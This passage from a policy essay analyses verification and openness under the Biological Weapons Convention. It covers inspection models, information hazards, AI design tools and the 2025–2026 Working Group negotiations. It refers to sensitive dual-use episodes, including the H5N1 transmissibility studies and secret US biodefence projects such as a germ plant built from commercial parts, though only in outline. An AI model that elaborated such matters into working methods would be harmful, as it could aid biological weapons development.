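A warning that B volunteers can do more to reassure A. Suppose the virus did leak, and that an innocent B would report this before A noticed anything half of the time, but a guilty B would do so only 10% of the time, for fear of drawing attention to its work. The chance of a leak followed by a prompt warning is then 0.5% if B is innocent (1% × 50%) and 0.2% if B is guilty (2% × 10%). The likelihood ratio is 0.4, so A's estimate that B is guilty falls from 7.3% to about 3%, even though B has admitted to an accident with a dangerous virus.

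Governments rarely behave this way unprompted. In April 1986 the Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl nuclear accident only after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Within five months, states had negotiated a convention that requires them to report such accidents at once if the radiation could cross a border. Apart from the general health rules, no treaty sets the same duty for an accident at a biological laboratory. If one did, a violator would have more reason to call early, because silence would be a breach. A could then infer less from a prompt call about whether the caller was a violator.

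## What openness costs, and why states hold back

An innocent government may keep quiet about an accident, or turn away visitors who would have cleared it, because openness would do it too much harm. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this harm is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. In their account, states can agree only if some level of monitoring would reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much about the monitored state's weaknesses that the other side would rather exploit them than keep the agreement.

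### A model with two limits

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B can arm in secret, and state A can respond by arming too or by attacking. Both would save a great deal if B stayed unarmed and A rewarded it with concessions. B must decide how much access to give A's inspectors.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the two requirements can conflict. State B gains 30 units from a weapons programme if state A misses it, and loses 10 if A detects it. If d is the chance of detection, B's average gain from cheating is 30 × (1 − d) and its average loss is 10 × d, so cheating stops being worthwhile when d reaches 75%.

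The agreement is worth 18 units to A. But A's inspectors also learn where B posts its guards and which vaccines it lacks, so each percentage point of detection adds 0.2 units to what A could gain by attacking. At 75% detection, an attack is worth 15 units and A prefers the agreement, but above 90% it would prefer to attack. The two states can therefore agree on any level of monitoring between 75% and 90%.

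If B's centre stood on an army base, inspectors would see more that was useful in a war. Suppose each point then adds 0.3 units. The upper limit falls to 60%, below the 75% needed to deter cheating, so no agreement is possible, even though both states would be better off with one.

Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring exposed no other secrets, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting the weapon. The monitored state could keep granting more access until it had no hope of cheating undetected. This assumes that enough access would reveal any programme. Their example is the Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq thoroughly at modest cost. But the group searched an occupied country and could question captured officials, so its success is weak evidence of what inspectors could do elsewhere. The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest number would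 not change their results much but that frequent ones would make agreement harder, and in biology they could well be frequent.

### Where biology and AI fall

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could watch the shipyard. They failed to limit aircraft. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have checked compliance, and Britain would not let them in.

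American and Soviet negotiators had a similar problem in the 1980s with medium-range missiles, which were small and mobile enough to avoid detection by satellites. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The 1987 treaty instead allowed close monitoring of a production plant. A sensor there could show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

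| What states want to limit | What inspectors need to see | What else they might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Nothing that spies cannot see | Little |
| Medium-range missiles | Missiles leaving a factory | Little, with the right sensor |
| Weapons work in a civilian laboratory | Samples, records and freezers | Trade secrets |
| Weapons work in an army laboratory | The same | Gaps in the country's defences |
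| A dangerous biological design tool | The model, its training data and its logs | How to copy the model |

Weapons work in biology is hard to tell apart from civilian work, a problem that applies more to aircraft than to battleships, so inspectors need a lot of access to catch it. How much else they would learn depends on the site, so states may be able to agree on inspections of civilian laboratories but not military ones. That would fit the record of the Trilateral Process, whose visits did not include the army sites.

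Counting AI chips would expose few of the owner's secrets, but it would also miss most biological design tools. An inspector with enough access to examine such a tool thoroughly may also be able to copy it.

States could make cheating easier to spot by banning related civilian activity as well as military activity. A ban on all high-containment laboratories would be fairly easy to check from the air, but it would also stop a lot of vaccine research. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this as a general dilemma, because states want to curb military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. Better sensors could also help, since a state that can see more by itself needs less cooperation from its rival. But as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out, technology that improves monitoring, including AI and small satellites, can also improve espionage,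 and the rival may have to hide more in response.

### What a refusal proves

Coe and Vaynman apply their model to Iraq, drawing on a 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz. While inspectors were looking for weapons, the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. The CIA had placed its own people in inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with plotters. The Special Security Office, which hid Iraq's weapons programmes, also guarded Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate it without learning how he protected himself. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to his palaces or to sites connected with this office.

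Koblentz reports finding no evidence for the rival explanation, that Iraq was bluffing to deter Iran. This is slightly overstated, because what Saddam told his FBI interrogator is some evidence for it. But Koblentz had recordings of Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' requests endangered the regime, and these are better evidence than what Saddam recalled as a prisoner.

A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of guilt when a state has other secrets in the same building. Suppose 90% of violators would refuse an intrusive inspection. If only 10% of innocent states would refuse, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises A's estimate from 7.3% to about 41%. If 60% of innocent states would refuse because they feared a coup or an air strike, the ratio is 1.5 and the estimate rises to about 11%. Senior American officials treated Iraq's refusals as strong evidence of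 guilt, although some intelligence analysts warned that fear for the regime might explain them.

Governments can also exaggerate the harm openness would do them. Before the 1987 missile treaty, Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. A state that refuses access should at least be able to say what kind of secret it is protecting and offer another way to address the concern.

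### Weak defences and dangerous knowledge

In 1933 the head of the British navy's ministry worried that inspectors would discover "the bareness of the cupboard". British stocks of war material were so low that the country's safety depended partly on keeping them secret. Biodefence has had at least one similar shortage. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States vaccinated only about 150,000 of its nearly 700,000 troops against anthrax, and about 8,000 against botulinum toxin. Iraq had filled bombs with both, and could have used an accurate account of American vaccine stocks to work out which was the better choice.

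A government can limit this risk by declaring what a biodefence programme is for and where it works, while keeping its results and stocks secret. A rival trying to judge whether a laboratory makes weapons doesn't need to know how many doses are stockpiled. Even a list of the agents studied reveals something, because an enemy can look for what is missing. The government could name broad families of agents in public and give the full list to inspectors.

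Some information would help an attacker no matter who published it. Specialists call this an information hazard. In 2011 two research teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked them to publish without the methods and to give the details only to people who needed them. Officials struggled to work out who those people were and how to reach them. The board reversed itself within months, and both papers appeared in full in 2012.

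This is a warning for any plan to share sensitive biology with a selected few, but two governments have an easier task than two journals because they know who the recipients are. They can also withhold the methods and results, where the hazard is greatest, because most of the reassurance comes from knowing the purpose of the work, who does it and where. State A can learn that B alters flu viruses, where and under whose supervision, without learning which mutations worked. This approach fails when A's suspicion is about the method itself, for example when A wants to know whether B has made a virus more transmissible than its vaccine work required.

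### Trade secrets and AI models

Brazil refused in 2004 to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency see the centrifuges at its new uranium enrichment plant, saying it had to protect its technology. The agency agreed to a compromise in which panels hid most of the machines and inspectors checked the pipes and the uranium going in and out. This worked because inspectors could account for the uranium without knowing how the centrifuges were built. Inspectors cannot account for living cells this way at a vaccine factory, because a vial of them can be grown into a tankful.

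AI models are even harder to protect because they are easy to copy. The largest Evo 2 model has 40 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, it would take up about 80 gigabytes and fit on a cheap portable drive. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the parameters of its LLaMA language model, and about a week later someone posted them online. A company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would have good reason to fear that foreign inspectors might leak it too.

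Joint testing is the best available way to protect a model's files, since the inspectors never see them. Unpublished training data needs the same protection, because a rival could use it to build a similar tool. Companies would also want to know who pays if a secret gets out. The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed confidentiality rules for its inspectors, but it exempts the inspectorate from liability if an inspector breaks them. A compensation fund would cost governments little if leaks were as rare as governments promised, and it would make that promise easier to believe.

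### Lists of targets

Iran submitted a working paper on the "Prohibition of Attacks on Peaceful Medical and Biological Facilities" before the BWC Working Group met in August 2026, CBW Events reports. The subject had become urgent for Iran after Israel attacked the country in June 2025 and the United States joined in. In December 2025, Iran told BWC members that Israel had deliberately hit "peaceful and declared" biological and public health facilities, including some that made vaccines.

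Iran has made similar complaints to members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Iran (2025) told them that the attacks had struck sites under the inspectorate's mandate, as well as nuclear facilities that inspectors were monitoring. It said that one target was the Shahid Meysami Group, which makes chemical defence equipment, and that it had reported some of the group's activities every year under the treaty.

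In April 2026 a strike hit the Pasteur Institute of Iran, a public health centre founded in Tehran in 1920. Iran's foreign ministry blamed the United States and Israel, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran condemns strike on century-old Pasteur Institute as 'beyond a war crime'* (2026). The Pasteur Network (2026), an international group that includes the institute, expressed concern about the reported damage.

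A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, alleges that Iran had moved biological weapons research into civilian institutions, including the Pasteur Institute, by the early 1990s. Radio Zamaneh, a Persian-language broadcaster based in the Netherlands, quotes a reply from Iran's Health Ministry that scientific institutions do not make such weapons anywhere in the world, and that the institute is under global oversight. This is a poor defence, because the Soviet Union hid much of its programme in civilian institutes and no international body inspects the Pasteur Institute for weapons. But a poor defence is not evidence that the allegation is true.

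If Iran's account is right, declaring a site did not protect it. Iran's complaints do not show that anyone used its declarations to choose targets, and the address of a century-old institute was already widely known. But a government that concludes that declaring a site offers no protection has less reason to declare the next one, and still less to reveal which floor holds the dangerous pathogens. Iran also suspended its cooperation with nuclear inspectors within weeks of the June attacks, which left outsiders knowing less about its enriched uranium than before.

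A ban on attacks would give states something in return for openness. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. The laws of war give special protection to dams and nuclear power stations but not to biological laboratories, although a strike on one could release a pathogen. (The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the treaty that contains this rule in any case.)

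Iran's proposal has two serious problems. Israel has never joined the BWC, so a decision by the treaty's members would not bind it. The word "peaceful" also doesn't settle who decides whether a laboratory qualifies, which matters because an attacker will say that the laboratory was making weapons. If listing a site were enough to protect it, a violator could list its weapons plant. Protection would be more credible if it covered only sites that accept visits. That would also give innocent states a better reason than violators to sign up.

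Openness can also supply material for false accusations, as when Russia used lists of pathogens against laboratories in Ukraine. Canada helped to organise an event on disinformation as a threat to the BWC during the August session, according to the programme published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. One remedy is to publish context along with the facts. A list showing that a laboratory stores anthrax looks less sinister with a note that veterinary laboratories in many other countries store it too. Secrecy would not have protected Ukraine, because an accuser can just as easily present secrecy as evidence.

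### Three secret American projects

The United States had good reasons both to hide and to declare the biodefence projects that *The New York Times* revealed in September 2001.

| Project | Who ran it | What it did | What officials wanted to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision, 1997–2000 | The CIA, through the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor | Built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet | How well the bomblet would spread an agent |
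| Bacchus, 1999–2000 | The Defense Threat Reduction Agency | Built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercial parts and grew a harmless relative of anthrax | Whether terrorists could do this unnoticed |
| Jefferson, from 1997 | The Defense Intelligence Agency | Planned to recreate an anthrax strain that Russian scientists had genetically modified | Whether the American vaccine would work against it |

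Disclosure can help an attacker. Publishing a failed vaccine test would show an enemy which strain to use, and a parts list for Bacchus could guide a terrorist. Bush administration officials told the newspaper that the wish to keep such projects secret was a "significant reason" for rejecting the 2001 inspection protocol.

Both the Clinton and Bush administrations held that the projects were defensive and therefore legal, and Pentagon lawyers approved Jefferson. The arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker reported in 2004 that several international lawyers disagreed. Clear Vision's legality was the most doubtful. The BWC allows biological agents in quantities justified by protective work, but its ban on weapons and delivery devices designed for hostile use has no exception for such work. Intelligence officials replied that Clear Vision's bomblets had no fuses and so were not working weapons.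 The treaty has no court to settle the dispute.

Whether declaring Clear Vision would have reassured anyone depends on how likely states with and without weapons programmes are to run such a test and to declare it. Suppose half of states with a programme would test a bomblet, and one in ten of those without. Suppose also that a tenth of the testers with a programme would declare the test, and half of the testers without one. A declared test then has a likelihood ratio of (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.5) = 1. It would not change a rival's estimate of the chance that the state has a weapons programme, because the declaration offsets the suspicion raised by the test. An undeclared test that journalists uncover has a ratio of (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.5) = 9, which would raise that estimate from 5% to 32%.

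A government benefits from declaring only if its secret is reasonably likely to be exposed. Otherwise, its rivals' estimate stays at 5% whether or not it declares. Exposure probably was reasonably likely in this case, because many agencies and contractors were involved and the press was free to publish.

The other two projects would have been easier to declare. The United States could have announced that it was using a harmless microbe to test how easily terrorists could build a germ plant, and kept the list of parts secret. Russian scientists had already described their anthrax strain in a scientific journal, so announcing a vaccine test against it would have revealed little until there was a result. Some governments would still have accused the United States of cheating, but they would have had to explain why a violator would announce the work.

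### Ways to reveal only part

Coe and Vaynman write that a trusted third party could in principle remove the conflict between openness and safety by examining everything and reporting only whether the state complies. Both sides have to believe that it is impartial and that the other side's spies have not penetrated it, and the UN inspectorate in Iraq did not meet the second condition. Rivals can sometimes build such a body themselves, though nobody has built one for biology. Since 1991 Argentina and Brazil have had a joint nuclear agency that sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian sites and vice versa.

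Summaries without technical detail are easier to arrange but also easier to fake. They work best when they include a few facts that outsiders can check, such as the name of a contractor or the number of animals a laboratory bought, even if the scientific results stay secret.

Delaying publication can also reduce the danger, but it has drawbacks. In 2013 researchers in California reported a new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because they knew of no antitoxin. By 2015 other scientists had tested the toxin and found that an existing antitoxin worked. The delay was prudent, but it made it harder for others to discover that the alarm was exaggerated. A government could publish the hash of a secret biodefence report now and the report itself in ten years, so that others could check that it had not been changed. But a worried rival would still have to wait ten years to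 read it.

Cryptographers have a more ambitious method, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe and colleagues demonstrated a physical version for nuclear warheads, using metal cubes in place of the weapons. The host secretly loads detectors with the reverse of the pattern a genuine warhead would produce, and a beam of neutrons then passes through the object being inspected. If the object is genuine, the two patterns add up to a uniform reading that reveals nothing about its design, while a fake produces a detectable mismatch.

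Related techniques already work in biology and AI. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, screens orders for synthetic DNA without seeing the customer's sequence or showing the customer its list of dangerous ones. Inspectors could use the same method to compare the contents of B's freezers with a list of pathogens. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues took under 15 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had produced a given output, without revealing the parameters. At that speed, a test of 1,000 short answers could take ten days, which is slow but acceptable for two governments.

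B could therefore prove a model's score without revealing the model, but it could still hold back some of its DNA or a better model. It also could not prove what the work was for, because a peaceful purpose, unlike a warhead, has no template to compare it with.

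## What blocks agreement among the treaty's members

Two governments can agree to use techniques like these, but a measure that applies to every member of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) needs consensus, meaning that none of the 189 members objects. In December 2022 the treaty's Ninth Review Conference set up a Working Group to look for measures that could win consensus. The conference gave the group 60 days of meetings over four years and urged it to finish by the end of 2025.

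The group missed that date. Its last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA, and the members' annual meeting follows on 14–16 December. As of early December, the results of both are pending.

### Seven topics, one package

The Working Group's mandate covers seven topics: cooperation in peaceful biology, advances in science, confidence-building, verification, national laws, help for a member that is attacked, and the treaty's organisation and finances.

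Governments want different things from this list. Many Western governments care most about openness and compliance. Many developing countries, most of which belong to the Non-Aligned Movement of about 120 states, want training, laboratories, equipment and fewer restrictions on what they can import. They cite Article X, in which members promise "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries cite Article III, which forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons. If a European government refuses to license the sale of a fermenter to Iran, it believes it is obeying Article III, while Iran complains that it is breaching Article X.

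Supporters and opponents of stricter export licensing both have a case. Iraq bought the growth media for its weapons programme from foreign companies, and stricter licensing might have stopped the sales. But a country that is refused a fermenter for its vaccine factory has lost something the treaty promised it, perhaps because a foreign official assumed the worst.

Any member can block any measure, so negotiators combine measures that different members want. The numbers here are invented to illustrate how much each side would gain or lose.

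| Measure | Exporting states | Importing states |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on verification | +4 | −2 |
| A well-funded cooperation programme | −2 | +5 |
| Both together | +2 | +3 |

If members voted separately on the verification talks and the programme, importing states would block the talks and exporting states would block the programme. Both sides gain from the package. But if exporting states insist on voluntary funding, importing states may expect so little money that they value the programme at only 1. The package would then leave them worse off by 1, and they would have reason to block all of it, including the talks.

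Linking the topics also lets a government hold up one paragraph to get its way on another. The transcript in the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group* shows Russia doing this on 18 August 2026. Russia would not approve a list of up to ten reserve experts for a science committee until another delegation accepted a paragraph elsewhere in the draft, probably the one on verification. Russia gave no other reason for objecting to the list.

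### What the draft report would create

Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador and Chair of the BWC Working Group, put the package together in the group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). Delegates have revised it many times since October 2025, so some details may differ in the final version. The package has four main parts.

The first is a mechanism for scientific advice, in which members would appoint experts to a large Review Group and a smaller Reporting Committee would write the reports. In February 2026 delegates agreed that this committee should have up to 25 members, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Temporary groups could study particular subjects, and AI would be an obvious choice.

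The committee would not judge individual countries, but it could help a country that suspects another. State A in the earlier example would overestimate the danger from B's secret centre if it underestimated how many innocent countries would build one. Scientists who know how laboratories in many countries work could correct that mistake.

Delegates disagreed about how often the committee should report. Russia wanted its advice to go to the five-yearly review conferences, because Article XII of the treaty gives them the task of reviewing new science. Britain replied that holding reports for five years would seriously undermine their value. A small group settled the matter the next day, with annual reports to members and a compilation for each review conference. Britain's argument is the better one, because the last review conference opened two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November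 2022, and a committee on the Russian schedule would still be waiting to report on what language models can do in biology.

Members also argued about whether the experts should declare conflicts of interest. Canada said that scientists do this routinely. Meyer asked whether members would blame the expert or the government that nominated her if she lied. Russia feared that governments would use groundless accusations to block experts' work, and India suggested making the declarations voluntary. A weak rule would matter most when the committee's advice was reassuring, because a government that distrusts the experts' sponsors will discount that advice.

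The second part of the package is a mechanism for cooperation. A steering group of 20 countries would choose projects, such as training for disease laboratories, and a voluntary fund would pay for them. Countries that received money would have to file a final report in a database. These reports would modestly improve transparency by showing what equipment and training a laboratory had received, and from whom.

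The third part concerns the annual CBM reports. The secretariat would train officials and compile factual information from the reports. Members would review the report forms at the 2027 review conference and every five years after that. The 2027 review would be the first realistic chance to add a question about biological design tools.

The last part, on verification, would only create another working group. The group would examine compulsory declarations, on-site and off-site verification methods, ways of investigating allegations, and whether the treaty needs its own inspectorate. Members could run practice inspections with companies and send the group their findings. The group would also consider how measures work in combination, which the VEREX experts of the 1990s mostly did not do. The verification section of the October 2025 draft does not mention AI, though it requires the group to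 take account of new technology.

The new group would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032, so a government worried about a rival's laboratory today could not expect an agreed inspection for at least six years. Meyer told delegates in August that they might have to find parts of the package that could start in 2027.

The BWC's secretariat would become permanent and grow from four staff to seven. It seems optimistic to expect the three new employees to support both mechanisms and much of the extra work on the annual reports.

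### Where the members disagree

#### Legally binding verification

Russia, China, Iran, India and the Non-Aligned Movement have called for legally binding verification for years. The United States rejected the last attempt in 2001 and questioned the words "legally-binding" again in August 2026. Some delegations would accept a binding core supplemented by voluntary measures.

In February the United States proposed limiting verification to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require members to destroy any they have. Other delegations wanted it to cover "all provisions" of the treaty. For some of them this includes Article X, so a verification body would also check whether rich countries were sharing their technology. The American proposal would come closer to checking what state A needs to know, but it would leave out Article III, which bans helping others acquire biological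 weapons. A country that secretly supplied another's weapons programme would be a serious violator. By the end of the August session, compromise wording based on Article I had settled most of this part of the draft.

A government that calls for binding inspections takes little risk as long as it expects the United States to refuse them. A violator could make the same call, so making it is almost no evidence that a government is complying. Russia's detailed proposals in the 1990s, which would have limited what inspectors could investigate, are a better guide to what Russia would accept.

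#### Military laboratories abroad

Russia wants the annual reports to cover military biological work outside a country's own territory. Its main target is the American programme that supports laboratories in Ukraine, Georgia and elsewhere. China has supported Russia on this. In 2022 it also voted with Russia in the Security Council on the Ukrainian laboratories, while India abstained.

The idea has some merit because a country could hide weapons work abroad, and the present forms make that easier. An honest American entry would also give other governments a list to check against what they see. But Russia has already rejected so many answers about these laboratories that another form is unlikely to satisfy it.

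In August Russia pressed for wording that would commit members to consider existing proposals, including its own, while other delegations promoted voluntary measures such as peer reviews. Iran and the United States both asked for more time to study Peru's compromise between the two. Members provisionally accepted an updated version that afternoon, but they have neither adopted nor rejected the Russian proposal itself.

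#### The Tianjin guidelines

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, the code of conduct that Chinese and American experts helped to write, are ten voluntary principles on matters such as ethics, training and the responsible publication of research. Hardly anyone objects to their content, but the treaty's members have spent years trying to agree on which verb to use when stating their position on the guidelines.

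China first wanted members to "endorse" the guidelines. The October 2025 draft had members "welcome" them as one useful model. By August 2026 the word had changed to "acknowledge", and China said it could not compromise further. Iran preferred to "take note" of them. The United States wanted to delete the sentence, according to CBW Events, and Russia opposed the deletion.

The United States supported endorsing the guidelines in 2022 but would not endorse them on their own in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The most likely reason is that Washington no longer wants to give special status to a document named after a Chinese city. The choice between "endorse" and another verb would not affect what a laboratory does. The dispute mainly shows how little goodwill the United States and China have for settling harder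 questions.

#### Who pays, and who decides

India pointed out in August that members had first discussed paying for the cooperation fund through compulsory dues. They dropped this idea in the search for consensus, so developing countries now depend on donors. The United States then objected to donations from non-members of the treaty, without explaining why. Barring these donations would exclude foundations, companies and the European Union, which is not a member although its countries are. The Netherlands warned that if the EU could not contribute, the Dutch government probably would not contribute separately.

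Members also disagree about how much influence donors should have. Under the October draft, a government that gave at least 10% of the fund's target could send an observer to the steering group, with the right to speak. Foundations and companies had to give at least 20%. Some delegations thought this gave donors too much power, while others thought donors would not pay without it. Russia objects to letting observers address BWC meetings at all.

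The dispute about consensus affects the whole draft. Many delegations want the annual meeting of members to have the power to make decisions, so that the new bodies can adapt between review conferences. Russia wants to leave such decisions to the review conferences and wants the draft to specify that decisions require consensus. Russia, Iran and Cuba opposed an American proposal to send the science committee's reports to the annual meeting.

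Members have given the annual meeting more power before. When the 2016 review conference could not agree on a programme of work, it passed the task to the following year's annual meeting, which agreed on one. Otherwise, members might have gone five years without a programme. But small countries have reason to value consensus, because it protects them from decisions that powerful countries make without them.

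### How close the members are

By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, either formally or in informal talks. The figure was about half in December 2025, counting only formal agreement, and 75% in February. Including passages with competing wording in brackets raises the total to 98.2%, according to the United Nations transcript of the last meeting.

These percentages overstate how close the members are, because they measure the amount of text and some of the hardest disputes take up very little of it. Several paragraphs are incomplete only because delegations disagree about the words "by consensus". All the agreement is also provisional. If members do not accept the whole report, none has to stand by the parts it approved earlier.

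At least four matters were open when delegates left Geneva:

- what to write about sanctions and export restrictions;
- who may give money to the cooperation fund, and what influence donors get;
- which decisions need consensus;
- what the annual meeting may decide.

Sanctions are probably the most difficult issue. India led talks between a group that included the United States, France, Germany, Italy and Australia and another that included Cuba, Iran, Belarus and China. The groups reached a provisional compromise, and one paragraph on transfers passed. But on the last afternoon, delegates were still disputing whether an advisory group "may", "should" or "will" report on cooperation. The United States and Germany wanted "may", and Iran wanted "will". The wording matters to both sides because a regular report would give Iran an official place to record each refusal to sell it equipment.

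Export licences could also be part of a better bargain. Sales records exposed Iraq's programme, and a country that buys openly leaves more such records than one that buys through middlemen to avoid controls. If exporters eased some restrictions in return for records of who received the equipment and how they used it, importing countries would get more equipment, and countries that suspect them would get more evidence. Nobody in the August talks appears to have proposed this.

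Richard Guthrie of CBW Events thinks that the great majority of delegations support the package and that a few are holding it up. He names Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions. By his account, the United States stood alone or nearly alone in August on donors and on whether the science mechanism should reflect regional and gender balance, which suggests that it was also holding up agreement. Staffing also caused some delays. Several delegations had only one person, who could not attend five small groups at once. Diplomats also change posts every few years, and Guthrie thought perhaps only a handful of those present in February had taken part in the briefings on scientific advice held before 2022.

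Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 review conference, told the August session that he was optimistic, but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding" and that members would not repeat the exercise. The warning is credible because members did not negotiate on verification for two decades after the failure of 2001, although diplomats have an interest in saying such things before a deadline.

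### Lewis's conditions for an agreement

James Lewis, a technology specialist writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank, doubts that the UN is the place to start. He argues in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026) that an agreement on AI and biological weapons would need a small number of participants who see the threat the same way and agree that governments must act on it.

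His model is the Cold War, when Soviet and American leaders remembered the Second World War and the Cuban missile crisis frightened them into a series of agreements. The BWC fits this model less well. The superpowers agreed on its text in 1971 without a comparable scare, and the United States had given up its biological weapons largely because it thought them useless. Shared fear may therefore be unnecessary for a ban that nobody checks, but it seems to matter more when governments have to accept inspectors. Iraq's gas attacks on Iranians and Kurds in the 1980s helped persuade states to accept them under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

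The condition that governments must believe in acting is close to a truism, since governments that do not want an agreement will not make one. On 31 August 2026, Lewis applied it to China and Russia, writing that they seemed unwilling to discuss the risks of AI seriously. Less than a month later, China and the United States agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel, so he was at least partly wrong about China. He could fairly reply that neither government has yet accepted any limit.

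Simple arithmetic would support his preference for few participants if members decided independently. If each of 189 members had a 99% chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99¹⁸⁹, or about 15%, compared with 98% for two countries. But most members follow a group or stay silent, and the outcome depends on perhaps ten governments. If each of those had an 80% chance of accepting, the chance of consensus would be about 11%, and winning over two or three of them would help far more than excluding a hundred quiet members.

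Past negotiations also give mixed evidence on whether smaller groups reach agreement more easily. About 40 countries negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention by consensus, and it has the most intrusive inspections of any global treaty. The Trilateral Process, a series of visits that Britain, Russia and the United States arranged in 1992, involved only three countries and collapsed. But the chemical talks succeeded after the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. This suggests that a few powerful countries may need to settle their differences before a larger group can complete an agreement.

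Lewis also warns that China might enter negotiations to slow the United States down, as it once proposed arms limits that covered American weapons but not its own. Any limit on AI carries this risk, because the side that chooses the threshold can set it just above its own best model. The risk is smaller for an exchange of information, which does not stop either side from building anything.

There has been some movement on his first condition. Meyer opened the August session by citing reports of AI-designed viruses, and UNODA lists a briefing for delegates by staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At another event, the United States and Germany presented AI tools for the treaty, postponing some uses until models mature and better data are available. But the fear that American and Chinese officials most clearly share is of terrorists, which gives neither government a reason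 to open its own military laboratories to outsiders.

### Ways round a deadlock

If the December session fails, governments that want more openness have several other routes.

| Route | What it could provide | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The 1925 Geneva Protocol | Better investigations of biological attacks, and scientific advice for them | Any check on development or production |
| A voluntary group | Visits and exchanges among willing countries, fairly soon | The countries that others worry about most |
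| An amendment to the BWC | Binding rules for the members that accept them | The members that refuse |
| A bilateral deal | Answers to one rival's particular questions | Everyone else, and protection from a quarrel between the two |

The Geneva Protocol bans the use of biological weapons in war. Guthrie reports that some individual delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum would serve better than the BWC, and he thinks the protocol would be an obvious choice. It has no equivalent of the BWC's Article X, so negotiators would not have to balance investigations against cooperation. Israel, which has never joined the BWC, is a party to the protocol. But the protocol does not prohibit developing or stockpiling weapons. State A wants to know what is happening inside B's centre before anyone uses a weapon, so an investigation that starts after an attack would come too late.

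If investigators could reliably identify an attacker, a secret programme would be less useful to its owner, and A would have less to fear from one. Such investigations do not require consensus among states. In 1982 the UN General Assembly voted, over Soviet opposition, to let the Secretary-General investigate alleged use of biological weapons.

A voluntary group could begin with practice visits, shared tests of AI models and fuller annual reports, but most states might not join. Suppose 30% of innocent states and 10% of violators would join. If B joined, A's estimate of the probability that B is a violator would fall from 7.3% to about 2.6%, close to the 2% at which A would stop hedging. If B stayed out, the estimate would rise only to about 9.2%, because most innocent states would stay out too. The group would therefore put very little pressure on a violator that ignored it.

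The campaign against landmines had the same weakness. Governments frustrated by consensus negotiations left them and wrote their own treaty in about a year, finishing in 1997. The United States, Russia, China and India have never joined it. A biological weapons treaty negotiated this way might be just as quick to write and have the same gaps in membership. Unlike the other routes, it could still produce a record of how often innocent laboratories fail a visit or misreport their work.

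The BWC can be amended, although its members have never completed the process. Under Article XI, an amendment takes effect for the members that accept it once a majority has done so. Ninety-five countries could therefore make declarations compulsory for themselves without leaving the treaty, and others could join later. An amendment would be more durable than an informal group, but governments would need years to ratify it. It could also split the membership, with each side claiming that only it took the treaty seriously.

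Bilateral deals are the best response to the security dilemma in one respect, because each government can ask for the exact evidence that would change its mind. The United States and China could add biology to their new incident channel without consulting Iran or Russia. But such a deal would not reassure third countries, and two rivals can easily settle for promises that neither can check.

In August 1992, India and Pakistan jointly promised never to develop, produce or use chemical weapons. In 1997, after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, India declared a stockpile of about 1,000 tonnes. The multilateral treaty required a detailed declaration, which inspectors checked. They also watched India destroy the last of the stockpile in 2009.
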